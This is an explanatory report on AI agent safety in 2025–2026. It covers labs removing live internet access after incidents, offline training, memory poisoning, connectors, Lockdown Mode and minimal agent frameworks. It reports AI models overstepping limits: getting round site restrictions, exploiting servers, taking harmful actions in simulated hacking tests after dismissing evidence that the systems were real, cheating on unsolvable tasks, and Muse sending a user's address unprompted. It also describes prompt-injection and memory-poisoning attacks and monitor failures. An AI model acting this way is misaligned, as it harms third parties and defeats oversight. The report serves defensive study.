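Both companies began by restricting the work they considered most dangerous. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced a temporary halt to some training and acknowledged that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to research.

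Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) made isolation the default for hacking tests, including those run by outside partners. Each test's sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model. A partner that needs internet access to test an unreleased model must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted actions. Anthropic also set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it.

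Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, using a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and getting round restrictions on data and web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than those it had reported in the summer, with minimal real-world effects. It nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

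OpenAI's policy followed on 23 October and covers the training of its most advanced models. The immediate cause was another incident. According to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026), a model in training got online through a configuration mistake on 20 September, and OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. A TechCrunch report carried in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…* (2026) quotes the company as citing the current state of alignment research (the attempt to make models behave as their developers intend), of monitoring, and of security on the internet itself.

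OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* argues for treating training differently from ordinary use because a model in development may not yet have completed the training that makes it safe. The October restrictions therefore don't stop customers' agents from browsing the web. Anthropic announced a restriction for evaluations, while OpenAI announced one for training.

OpenAI intends to keep its restriction until it has stronger security measures. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxed research as part of the company's approach. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a return to live access.

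### Training on stored and simulated pages

Companies train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the task involves the web, the agent runs a search or requests a page, reads the result, and decides what to do next.

A developer can let an agent search and read web pages offline by keeping its search and page-fetching tools but connecting them to saved pages instead of the live web. OpenAI built a large indexed collection of such pages. When the agent searches, the tool looks through the index, and when the agent opens a result, the tool returns the saved copy. For example, an agent asked when a museum reopens can search, open the museum's page and read the date much as it would online, without sending a request to the museum's website.

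An agent can't book a ticket using saved pages from a museum's site, because there is no server to accept the booking. For that task, the developer needs a simulation, such as a working imitation of the site with a practice database. The scoring program can then check the database to see whether the agent booked the right day.

| | Live web | Saved pages | Simulated site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | The current page | The page as it was when saved | Whatever the developer put there |
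| A page nobody planned for | Usually available | Missing | Missing |
| Submitting a form | Can change a real service | Does nothing | Changes a practice database |
| Repeating the task | The page may have changed | Same page each time | Same starting point each time |

Offline training has benefits besides safety. An agent that meets the same pages on every attempt is easier to score fairly, and its training doesn't send thousands of automated visits to popular websites. But the agent gets less practice with the difficulties of the real web, such as redesigned pages, failed payments, and sites that block automated visitors. Developers can imitate these problems, but only the ones they think of.

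OpenAI does not appear to have published a measurement of how the change affected its models' abilities, and Ammon News reported that it remained to be seen whether offline training would work as well. Earlier research on much smaller models is fairly encouraging. *ZeroSearch* (Sun et al., 2025) trained models to use a search engine by having another language model write the search results. When the simulator was large enough, the trained models answered questions at least as well as models trained with real search. The researchers wanted to save money and control the quality of the search results, not to improve safety.

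*WebShop* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, tested a task closer to ordinary browsing. They built an imitation shop with more than a million real products and trained agents to find items that matched a description. The agents could then do some of the same tasks on the real Amazon and eBay sites, though people did much better. Both studies suggest that searching and reading carry over from a simulation to the real web. They provide less evidence about long tasks that involve logins, payments and other people, which companies now want agents to do.

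Gaps in the offline web could also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic warns that when a test has no solution, agents often look for other ways to complete it, and are then more likely to exceed what they are allowed to do. It has also found that training tasks a model can complete only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. If a task depends on a page nobody saved, cheating could become the only way to complete it. Developers who replace the live web therefore need to check that each task can still be completed without cheating.

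Cutting off the internet also makes tests less realistic. The UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access because an attacker would have it, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do in an attacker's hands. An offline test may also misrepresent how a model behaves. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and ran newer models through it. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about concluding that they would do the same on the real internet.

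### Switching access off and making it unavailable

Some agents that were cut off from the internet, or from each other, reconnected. Switching off a capability by changing a setting or removing a tool therefore doesn't necessarily make it unavailable. It is unavailable only if the agent can't get it back even after hours of trying, and a developer can find out whether it can only by testing.

The difference mattered less when models gave up easily, because a simple block is enough for an agent that stops at the first refused connection. The model that OpenAI described in July kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, so it might find any flaw in the block. In a product, a block like Codex's mainly has to withstand an agent that an outsider has fooled, but in training and testing it may also have to withstand one that nobody has attacked and that keeps trying to finish its task.

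In Anthropic's July incidents, the connection was already open, so the models did not have to work to get online. The company found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have a model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. If a model unexpectedly gets online, a separate classifier blocks the action and ends the task.

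Testers also made things worse by telling the models they were offline. Anthropic concluded that Claude, after being told that its surroundings were simulated, tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. The internal research model spent a long time testing its connection and decided that it was looking at a replica of the entire internet. A failed block can be more dangerous than an open connection that everyone knows about if it leads an agent to treat real companies as practice targets. Anthropic now recommends telling the model that it should not access the internet, an instruction that still applies if the block fails.

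Better information would not have prevented all of the harmful behavior. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with changes that made it clearer the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreated hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved badly in about 30% of cases.

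Anthropic also checked which of its guardrails would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which is good support for isolation, provided the isolation works.

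Before resuming training, OpenAI ran a much larger test of its isolation by instructing its strongest models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to break through its security barriers and reach the internet. The test used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Kitson reports that the models found weaknesses, and that OpenAI contributed fixes to several widely used open-source programs as a result. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, but expects that more capable models may find unknown flaws. The test is strong evidence about the models that took part but weaker evidence about later ones, so OpenAI would have to repeat it as models improve.

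### Was isolation impractical?

Before OpenAI announced its policy, people who knew the laboratories well argued that isolation would be very hard. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would require research teams to work inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else". Adler doubted that the safety benefits would outweigh the drawbacks for a company that did this alone.

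An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI had made a different objection in September, replying to people who kept asking why the company couldn't just unplug its models. The engineer wrote that sandboxing training runs was not easy, because the runs need many tools and resources from many fields, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments in which models train.

Weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models offline. This doesn't refute Adler, who was describing something stricter. If a data centre has no connection to the internet, nobody outside can use it, including the company's own researchers. OpenAI cut off the models but kept the connections that its staff and systems need. According to Kitson, the company still considers complete isolation unfeasible, because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections. A model might find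 a way to use any remaining connection, so OpenAI's version provides less protection than a data centre with none.

The engineer's objection applies more directly to what OpenAI did, and it was right about the difficulty. The company had to build a substitute for the web, strengthen its sandboxes and stop much of its research while it moved the work to the new setup. It could do this because it had the money and staff, and because the incidents had made the old setup disruptive too. The September incident alone delayed its main training work by almost two weeks. A university group or a small testing company would find the same project much harder, though it could still run a hacking test on a machine with no route to the internet.

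Adler's doubt about the benefits is harder to settle. Isolation would have prevented the known incidents, but most of them did limited damage, and neither company has published how much money isolation cost or how much it reduced the abilities of its models. The case for isolation rests mainly on what a more capable model might do with the same access. Adler's concern about one company bearing the burden alone had also become less pressing by the end of October, when both OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted some form of restriction.

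## What is gained and lost when an agent has no memory or access to other accounts?

Cutting an agent off from the internet protects strangers as well as its user, while leaving out memory and connected accounts mainly protects the user by keeping private information away from an agent that might leak or misuse it. OpenAI and Anthropic both left out some of this access when they launched agents in the summer of 2025. By the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI were selling personal agents whose main attraction was how much they remembered and how many accounts they could use.

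### How an agent remembers

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. To give an agent lasting memory, developers add software that saves text and later adds some of it to the model's input. Oracle's *Long-Term Memory Support for Agents* describes a typical design. At regular intervals during the day, the software writes short summaries of past conversations and stores them separately for each user and each agent. When a user returns, the software searches for relevant summaries.

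At first, ChatGPT's memory saved a fact mainly when the user asked it to or strongly hinted that it should, and it added the saved facts to every new chat. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, this process combines information from many conversations without being asked. Willison reported that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of the user's earlier chats and put it in the hidden instructions at the start of each new chat. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

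Automatic memory is more convenient but harder to check. In 2024, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, so an alert user could catch a false entry straight away. When a background process writes the memory, users have to look through their settings to see what it contains.

### What one planted entry can do

Without memory, a prompt injection normally loses its effect when the conversation ends. In an attack called memory poisoning, an attacker gets an agent that has memory to save something, which the agent may recall in later sessions, long after the malicious page or email is gone.

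In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (Embrace The Red, 2024), Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a document can change what ChatGPT remembers. When a user asked about a Google document that contained such instructions, ChatGPT saved each of the document's bullet points as a memory and used them in a new chat. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

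Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested whether an ordinary user could poison an agent's memory just by sending it requests. They attacked an agent that shopped online, one that looked up hospital records and one that answered multiple-choice questions. Each agent stored past requests along with its own reasoning, and retrieved the three to five most similar entries as examples when a new request arrived. All of an agent's users shared the same memory. The attacker wanted the agent to mix up two things, for example by fetching one patient's prescription when someone asked for another's.

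In each experiment, Dong and colleagues mixed 10 or 15 malicious requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then tested the agent on new requests. On average, 98.2% of the malicious requests planted the intended record, and 76.8% of later requests that mentioned the victim produced the attacker's result. This attack success rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. The hospital and shopping agents handled unrelated requests almost as well as before, so their other users would have had little reason for suspicion.

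These rates probably overstate the danger to a personal assistant. If an assistant keeps each user's memory separate, a stranger cannot write to it by sending requests and has to plant the entry through something the assistant reads. The memories in the experiment also started empty or nearly empty. On one hospital dataset, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, though it stayed above 80% on the other two datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticises the original tests for largely using idealised conditions.

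Filtering did not work well as a defence. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check each request before the agent saw it. When its instructions described this particular attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on one hospital dataset but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. When told more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests.

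Later studies have poisoned assistants through outside content. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks that made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about the user, which they could then use in later conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found that planted instructions influenced later sessions in both. Hermes was much more vulnerable, partly because it loads its saved memory automatically at the start of every session. The paper concludes that saving and recalling more freely helps agents with long tasks but makes them proportionally easier to poison.

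An agent doesn't always act on a poisoned memory that it recalls. *MemoryDojo* (2026) planted an entry in the first session and measured how many later tasks met the attacker's goal. With one memory system, an agent running on a GLM model recalled the entry every time it could have, but only about 15% of later tasks met the goal. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the entry 72% of the time, and 46% of later tasks met the goal. At that rate, one successful injection would affect about nine of the next twenty tasks, whereas without memory it would affect only the task in progress.

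*MemPoison* (2026) found memory corruption rates of about 55% to 67% across ten agents without defenses. Memories were easiest to corrupt when the agent kept incoming text whole, and hardest when it broke the text into separate facts. Entries from tools or other agents did more damage than those typed by users. Connecting an agent to more services therefore gives attackers more effective ways to corrupt its memory.

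### ChatGPT agent launched without memory

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could operate a web browser, run commands in a terminal (a text window for controlling a computer), and read from services such as Google Drive through connectors. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company disabled memory at launch to reduce the risk that attackers would use prompt injections to steal information from it. Disabling memory also prevented attackers from planting harmful content there.

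OpenAI also limited the terminal's network access, mostly to downloading images and certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. It said it "may revisit" both restrictions. OpenAI said it was being more cautious in general because this agent had more tools at once than its earlier ones, so a successful injection could do more harm.

OpenAI's tests support that caution. When the agent worked in its browser and an attack tried to steal information already in the conversation, the agent resisted in 78% of cases. When the attack required the agent to fetch the information first, it resisted in 67%. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent with fewer tools, did slightly better when running on the o3 model, scoring 80% and 75%. These scores are for the model alone, without the monitors and filters that OpenAI added.

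Leaving out memory protected only what was in memory. The agent could still read a connected mailbox or file store, and an attacker could try to steal data from those. OpenAI probably gave up memory because it was the smaller loss. An agent can research a trip without knowing the user's past chats, but it needs access to the mailbox to reply to email.

OpenAI also left memory out of the Atlas agent that October. It is unclear whether the company ever restored memory to ChatGPT agent. The product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, lists its safeguards without mentioning memory. ChatGPT agent is no longer available, so the page directs users to ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks across connected apps and files.

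The workspace agents OpenAI introduced in April 2026 remember context across projects, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces workspace agents in ChatGPT to automate team tasks*. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent without memory about nine months earlier. It does not appear to have said which improvement in its defences, if any, made memory safe to include.

### How connectors multiply the reach of a mistake

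An agent can accidentally expose private information by copying it from one service into another where it doesn't belong. For example, it might copy a detail from a medical letter in the user's file store into a calendar invitation that colleagues can see.

If an agent can read and write in n services, it can move information from each one to any of the other n − 1, which gives n(n − 1) routes. Five services have 20 routes, and ten have 90. Most routes will never cause trouble, and some matter far more than others, but the number of possible accidents grows much faster than the number of services.

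Access to a mailbox extends the agent's reach further, because other services send password reset codes there. OpenAI's help page gives the example of an agent that checks the user's email and calendar to plan a group dinner. While looking for restaurants, it reads a malicious comment with instructions to find a reset code in Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. The attacker might then use the code to take over an account that the user never connected to the agent.

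Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent connected to a credit card account can read its whole transaction history within seconds. The user can disconnect the account later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has read.

### The sites that Anthropic blocked in Chrome

A browser agent can reach any account the user is logged in to, without a connector for each one. Anthropic began testing such an agent in Google's Chrome browser in August 2025, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says the company blocked websites in certain high-risk categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content, but does not give a reason for each. Keeping the agent away from banks limits what an attacker could steal, while Anthropic may have had legal or reputational reasons for blocking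 the other two categories.

Anthropic also published attack rates from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the agent working in a mode that asks for fewer approvals. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. New safeguards lowered the overall rate to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields, they lowered the rate from 35.7% to zero.

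The 11.2% figure measures how often attacks fooled the agent, so it can't show how much blocking sites helped. Blocking sites limits what a successful attack can do, but it doesn't protect the same information stored elsewhere, such as in a bank statement in the user's inbox.

Anthropic tested the browser agent again when it released Claude Opus 4.5, using an automated attacker that tried many known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, the new model had an attack success rate of 1.4%. Most of the gain came from the safeguards. On the older Claude Sonnet 4, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, while switching to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards reduced it only to 7.6%. Anthropic then opened the agent to everyone on the Max plan but warned that "no browser agent is immune".

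Anthropic has since relaxed its block on financial sites. According to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent can now open them with the user's permission, but adult and pirated sites are still blocked. The page reports an attack rate below 0.08% in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8. Those tests differ from the ones in 2025, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, and Anthropic does not say that the lower rate is why it relaxed the block. It still advises users not to manage their finances with the agent and prohibits it from trading stocks.

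### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes capabilities only for users who ask for it. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presented it in February 2026 as a setting for organisations with staff at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and said most users did not need it. It reached personal accounts four months later.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests but leaves memory on, which is nearly the reverse of ChatGPT agent at launch, which had no memory but could browse the live web. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the setting changes.

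| | ChatGPT agent at launch | ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off | Unchanged |
| Web browsing | Live | Stored pages only |
| Network access for code | Limited downloads | None for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor |
| Connected apps | Available | Restricted on personal accounts; chosen by administrators in managed workspaces |
| Agent mode | The product itself | Off |
| Who is covered | Every user | Users or staff for whom someone turns it on |

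Each design removes a different part of the lethal trifecta. Blocking outgoing requests, as Lockdown Mode does, protects everything the user has stored, including memories, while disabling memory protects only the memories. But the user loses much more with Lockdown Mode, because it also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis.

Lockdown Mode has gaps, and OpenAI acknowledges several of them. Connected apps in a managed workspace can still leak data, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. Memory also stays on, so a false memory saved in Lockdown Mode could influence a later chat after the user turns the mode off, which takes two clicks.

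Because the mode is optional, people who don't need the protection lose nothing, but it protects only those who know they are at risk and can find the setting. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people use it. Alongside the mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which at least warn other users about features such as internet access in Codex. It plans to remove each label once its defences are good enough for general use.

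### The personal agents of autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with its own app, in September 2026, and OpenAI introduced its dots on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a dot as an always-on agent that keeps working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) groups dots with Muse, OpenClaw and Grok Bots, another recent line of personal agents.

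These products rely on permissions for safety, whereas the agents of 2025 relied partly on having capabilities left out. A dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, and its user decides what it can do without asking. Dots are off by default for Enterprise customers.

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, shows how easily such permissions can go wrong. Matt Robb, an early user of Muse who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside Robb's house late at night to collect the keyboard. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup, given out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

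This happened because Robb had granted Muse an "always allow" permission when first connecting it to Marketplace. An updated version of the article, carried by KSL, adds that the address was in a template Robb had given the agent for replying to buyers. Muse therefore had both the address and permission to send it. Robb had assumed it would check before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

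No attacker was involved, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, and lasting memory may have played no part. Preventing this would have required either giving Muse a reason to stop and ask or removing its ability to send messages by itself. Muse also made an ordinary error with another item, apparently suggesting that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum price. Meta acknowledged the pricing error without further comment. Robb disconnected Muse from most apps but would consider using it again.

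In another case, the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read notifications on a Mac, including private messages, without being given that access. Meta's spokesperson replied that users have to turn on two settings before Muse can do this, and Aten denied turning them on. The dispute is unresolved, but in October Apple announced new controls on what agents can access on its computers.

Giving an agent access to a user's accounts also puts other people's privacy at risk. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it. A user deciding whether to risk connecting a mailbox is therefore partly deciding for them.

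### What users lose

When an agent has no memory, users have to repeat their preferences and explain ongoing work in each session. When it can't access their other accounts, they have to copy information in and act on the results themselves. Copying is slow, but it lets the user choose which email or document the agent sees. The biggest loss is work the agent could do while the user is away, such as monitoring an inbox.

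There is little published evidence on how many more tasks an agent completes with memory or connectors than without them. According to OpenAI figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's accuracy in recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and its success in following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures compare a newer version of ChatGPT's memory with an older one, so they don't measure how well users would manage without it.

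Evidence of demand is somewhat better. The Associated Press reported that downloads of Muse had "skyrocketed" since its launch, though it gave no number. In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than 70% of people who used ChatGPT's health feature let it use their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI then made this access the default for new health connections, unless users had chosen a stricter setting for all their plugins. The 70% includes only people who chose to use the health feature, so the share among all ChatGPT users is presumably lower.

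Some users would rather do without memory. While testing ChatGPT, Willison realized that it had his location from earlier chats, and he had to rerun the whole experiment. He complained that memory adds conditions that can "invisibly affect the output" of a model that is already hard to understand.

### Partial omissions

Memory and connectors can be limited without being removed. In ChatGPT, a project is a folder of related chats and files, and its owner can restrict it to project-only memory. ChatGPT then uses earlier conversations from that project but nothing from outside it, and keeps the project's information out of other chats. A consultant could give each client a separate project, so that a false memory planted by one client's document would not affect work for another, though it could still affect every later chat in the same project.

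An agent can also read its memory without adding to it. Since August 2026, users have been able to let a temporary chat in ChatGPT use their memories, and the chat creates no new ones unless they save it. Someone could open a suspicious document in such a chat with little risk of creating a lasting false memory. However, an attacker could still try to steal the existing memories through a prompt injection. OpenAI disabled memory in ChatGPT agent because of this danger.

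Read-only connectors reduce the number of places where information can end up. If an agent can read five services but write in only one, there are 4 routes between services instead of 20. OpenAI's guidance for Lockdown Mode likewise treats reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to it, and recommends allowing writing only if nobody untrusted can see the result. A read-only connection to Marketplace would have let Muse draft replies but not send Robb's address. But Robb would then have had to send each reply, and had tried Muse to avoid that work.

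For browser agents, Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. A profile keeps its own logins, so the agent can open a bank's website there but not the user's account. This also protects accounts that a list of blocked sites would miss, such as a small clinic's patient portal. The protection disappears if the user logs in to the bank from that profile and stays logged in.

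Password managers solve a narrower problem. 1Password's tool for Claude fills in the login itself, so the agent never sees the password and can't reveal it. Once the login succeeds, though, the agent can use the account as it would any other page open in the browser.

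## Are minimal agent frameworks safer, and should agents be able to modify themselves?

An agent framework with few features can still do almost anything if one of them is a command shell, a program that carries out typed commands on a computer. Pi, a small framework for coding agents, gives the model a shell and never asks the user to approve a command. Its developer left out most of what larger frameworks include to keep Pi simple, but Pi can do most of the missing work through the shell. Users can also have Pi write new functions for itself, so the feature list at installation doesn't reliably show what the agent will be able to do a month later.

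### What Pi leaves out

Mario Zechner, a programmer, built Pi because he liked the early Claude Code but disliked what it became. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025), he complains that he had no use for 80% of Claude Code's functions, and that each release broke his workflow by changing the instructions and tools the model received. His rule for Pi was "if I don't need it, it won't be built".

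By default, Pi gives the model four tools, which read files, write files, edit files and run shell commands. The instructions and tool descriptions total fewer than 1,000 tokens. Zechner left out the following:

| Left out | Zechner's reason | What Pi can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Tool descriptions fill the model's input even when nobody uses the tools | Run ordinary command-line programs |
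| Sub-agents (helpers that take on part of a task) | The user cannot see what the helper does | Start another copy of itself from the shell |
| Plan mode | Asking the agent to plan first is usually enough | Write the plan to a file |
| To-do lists | They confuse models more than they help | Keep the list in a file |
| Background commands | They add complexity and are hard to observe | Use tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running |
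| Web search and page fetching | None given | Download pages with curl, a standard command |
| Permission prompts | They are mostly "security theater" | Nothing; commands run unchecked |
| A limit on the number of steps | He never found a use for one | Nothing; the agent runs until it finishes |

MCP tool descriptions can use many tokens before the user has asked for anything. Zechner cites a popular server for controlling a browser whose 21 tool descriptions use 13,700 tokens, and another whose 26 descriptions use 18,000. Either set takes up 7–9% of the text the model can consider at once.

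Zechner never cites danger as a reason for leaving out a capability. Two of the features he omits, permission prompts and step limits, are guardrails, so leaving them out gives the agent more freedom.

To test whether such a small agent could compete, Zechner ran Pi with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks for agents. Pi came sixth on the public leaderboard, according to the written summary of his talk *Building pi in a World of Slop* (2026). The ranking doesn't separate the effect of the framework from that of the model, because the developers of competing frameworks used the models they preferred. Terminus 2, the benchmark team's agent, offers a better comparison. It only sends keystrokes to a terminal and reads the output, yet it often outscored more complex agents, including some that companies had built for their own models.

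Coding agents therefore seem to lose little without special-purpose tools, as long as they keep the terminal. But Terminal-Bench only measures how many tasks an agent completes, so an agent that any stranger could hijack would get the same score as a secure one that completed the same number.

### One shell can replace a list of tools

Suppose a user downloads a stranger's project and asks Pi to get it running. The project's instructions contain a hidden request to find the user's saved passwords and send them to a website. Pi has no email connector, no MCP and no web tool, but it can read the passwords with one shell command and upload them with another. A shell and a network connection supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and none of the eight omissions in the table removes any of them.

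Zechner likewise argues that once an agent can write and run code, "it's pretty much game over". Cutting off the network would stop data theft, but he thinks it would make the agent mostly useless, and he expects attackers to find ways around an allowlist. He says everybody already runs agents without checks to get work done, so Pi makes this the only option. He suggests that users who are uncomfortable with that run Pi inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, or choose another tool.

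Zechner is right that an agent with a shell can get around most tool-by-tool restrictions. His case against guardrails is weaker. Most interactive Claude Code sessions in August 2026 started with permission checks on, so not everybody does without them. A classifier can also do the checking, as in Claude Code's auto mode, so checks don't have to be prompts that a tired user clicks through. OpenAI's Codex had no network access at launch.

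Users can also start Pi without the shell, leaving only the tools for reading and searching files. Pi then can't change files, run programs or upload anything by command. The hidden request in the stranger's project could still distort Pi's answer, but it couldn't make Pi send the passwords to a website. Zechner suggests this setting for planning but warns users that they "won't be happy with that".

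Smallness itself has some security value. Economy of mechanism, the old rule that simple designs are easier to inspect, applies to Pi's code. An agent without MCP also loads no tool descriptions written by strangers. But users can undo this advantage by adding the missing features. *pi-mcp-adapter* (nicopreme, 2026), an add-on by an outside developer, gives Pi access to MCP and relies on 13 other packages. It had 2.2 million monthly downloads in November 2026, though automated installations probably account for some of them. Its users still have MCP code on their computers, but that code comes from a developer outside Pi.

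### NanoClaw was kept small for security

The personal assistant OpenClaw runs on Pi. Gavriel Cohen, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to manage sales for a marketing agency and connected it to WhatsApp and other services. He found it valuable but alarming, and told The Register that the worry was "literally keeping me up at night", according to *What if the answer to AI agent security isn’t better patches*. Cohen had given OpenClaw its own computer, but his Chrome profile and social media accounts were on it, so the agent could still reach them.

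Cohen built NanoClaw in response. It has a small codebase, like Pi, but its main protection is isolation. NanoCo, the company that maintains it, says every active session runs in its own container and can access only the files the user gives it. Passwords and keys stay in a separate vault by default, so the agent never holds them. Users install only the messaging services they want. In March 2026, Docker (2026) announced that NanoClaw could run each agent in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that is harder to break out of than an ordinary container.

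In the example of the stranger's project, a NanoClaw agent could be fooled as easily as a Pi agent and could run the same command to look for passwords, but it would be searching a container that holds only the files for that session. The protection comes from what the container leaves out, so it would work equally well around a framework with many features.

A NanoClaw agent still has access to the information and accounts it needs for its work. If Cohen let one read the customer list and answer WhatsApp messages, a malicious message might cause it to send the list to a stranger. The vault keeps the agent from revealing a key, but the agent can still misuse any service it reaches with that key. A container also does little to prevent bad advice or a badly worded reply to a customer.

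NanoCo and Docker are describing their own products, and neither cites an independent test of how well the isolation works. Demand for a more isolated assistant seems real, though. Docker reported that NanoClaw had more than 20,000 GitHub stars and 100,000 downloads about a month after its launch.

Pi has no permission system of its own and runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it. Its documentation explains how to put the whole agent in a container or send its commands to a small virtual machine. Unlike NanoClaw, Pi doesn't provide this isolation by default, so it protects only the users who set it up.

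### Pi added MCP ten months later

In November 2025, Zechner wrote that Pi "does not and will not support MCP". Version 0.99 added built-in MCP support on 29 September 2026, according to *Does Pi support MCP?* (2026), a guide by Parallel, which sells an MCP service. Users can switch the support off.

Pi's *Changelog* announces the change without giving a reason. The new version addresses Zechner's original objection by keeping tool descriptions out of the model's input until a script looks them up. The add-on's downloads suggest that popular demand may also have played a part, and commercial plans may have too. Zechner had taken Pi to a company called Earendil in April 2026, as he explained in *I've sold out* (2026). Version 1.0.0 came out two days after MCP arrived, according to Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), and added a sign-in for a service called Radius that also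 sets up Radius's MCP server.

Pi left MCP out for practical reasons, not for safety, so adding it doesn't show that anyone abandoned a safety measure. It does show how quickly a firm refusal can change once the practical objection is gone. The addition had little effect on what Pi could do in principle, because the agent could already reach MCP servers through the shell with a program called mcporter. But it made these connections easier and therefore probably more common, and each one brings in more outside text.

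Built-in MCP also created more secrets to protect. According to nicopreme, who has an interest in the comparison, Pi stores the sign-in tokens for MCP services in a plain file in the user's home directory, while the add-on uses the operating system's protected store. An agent with a shell and the user's permissions can read such a file.

Pi gained some guardrails during the same year. Version 0.79.0 began asking users whether they trust a project before loading its settings, instructions and packages, according to Pi's *News*. This addresses part of the danger in the stranger's project example, though a user who wants to run the project will probably say yes. Most of the other omissions remain. Bader's reference entry *Pi*, updated in November 2026, still describes an agent with four active tools and no built-in plan mode, to-do list or sub-agents.

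### Agents that write their own functions

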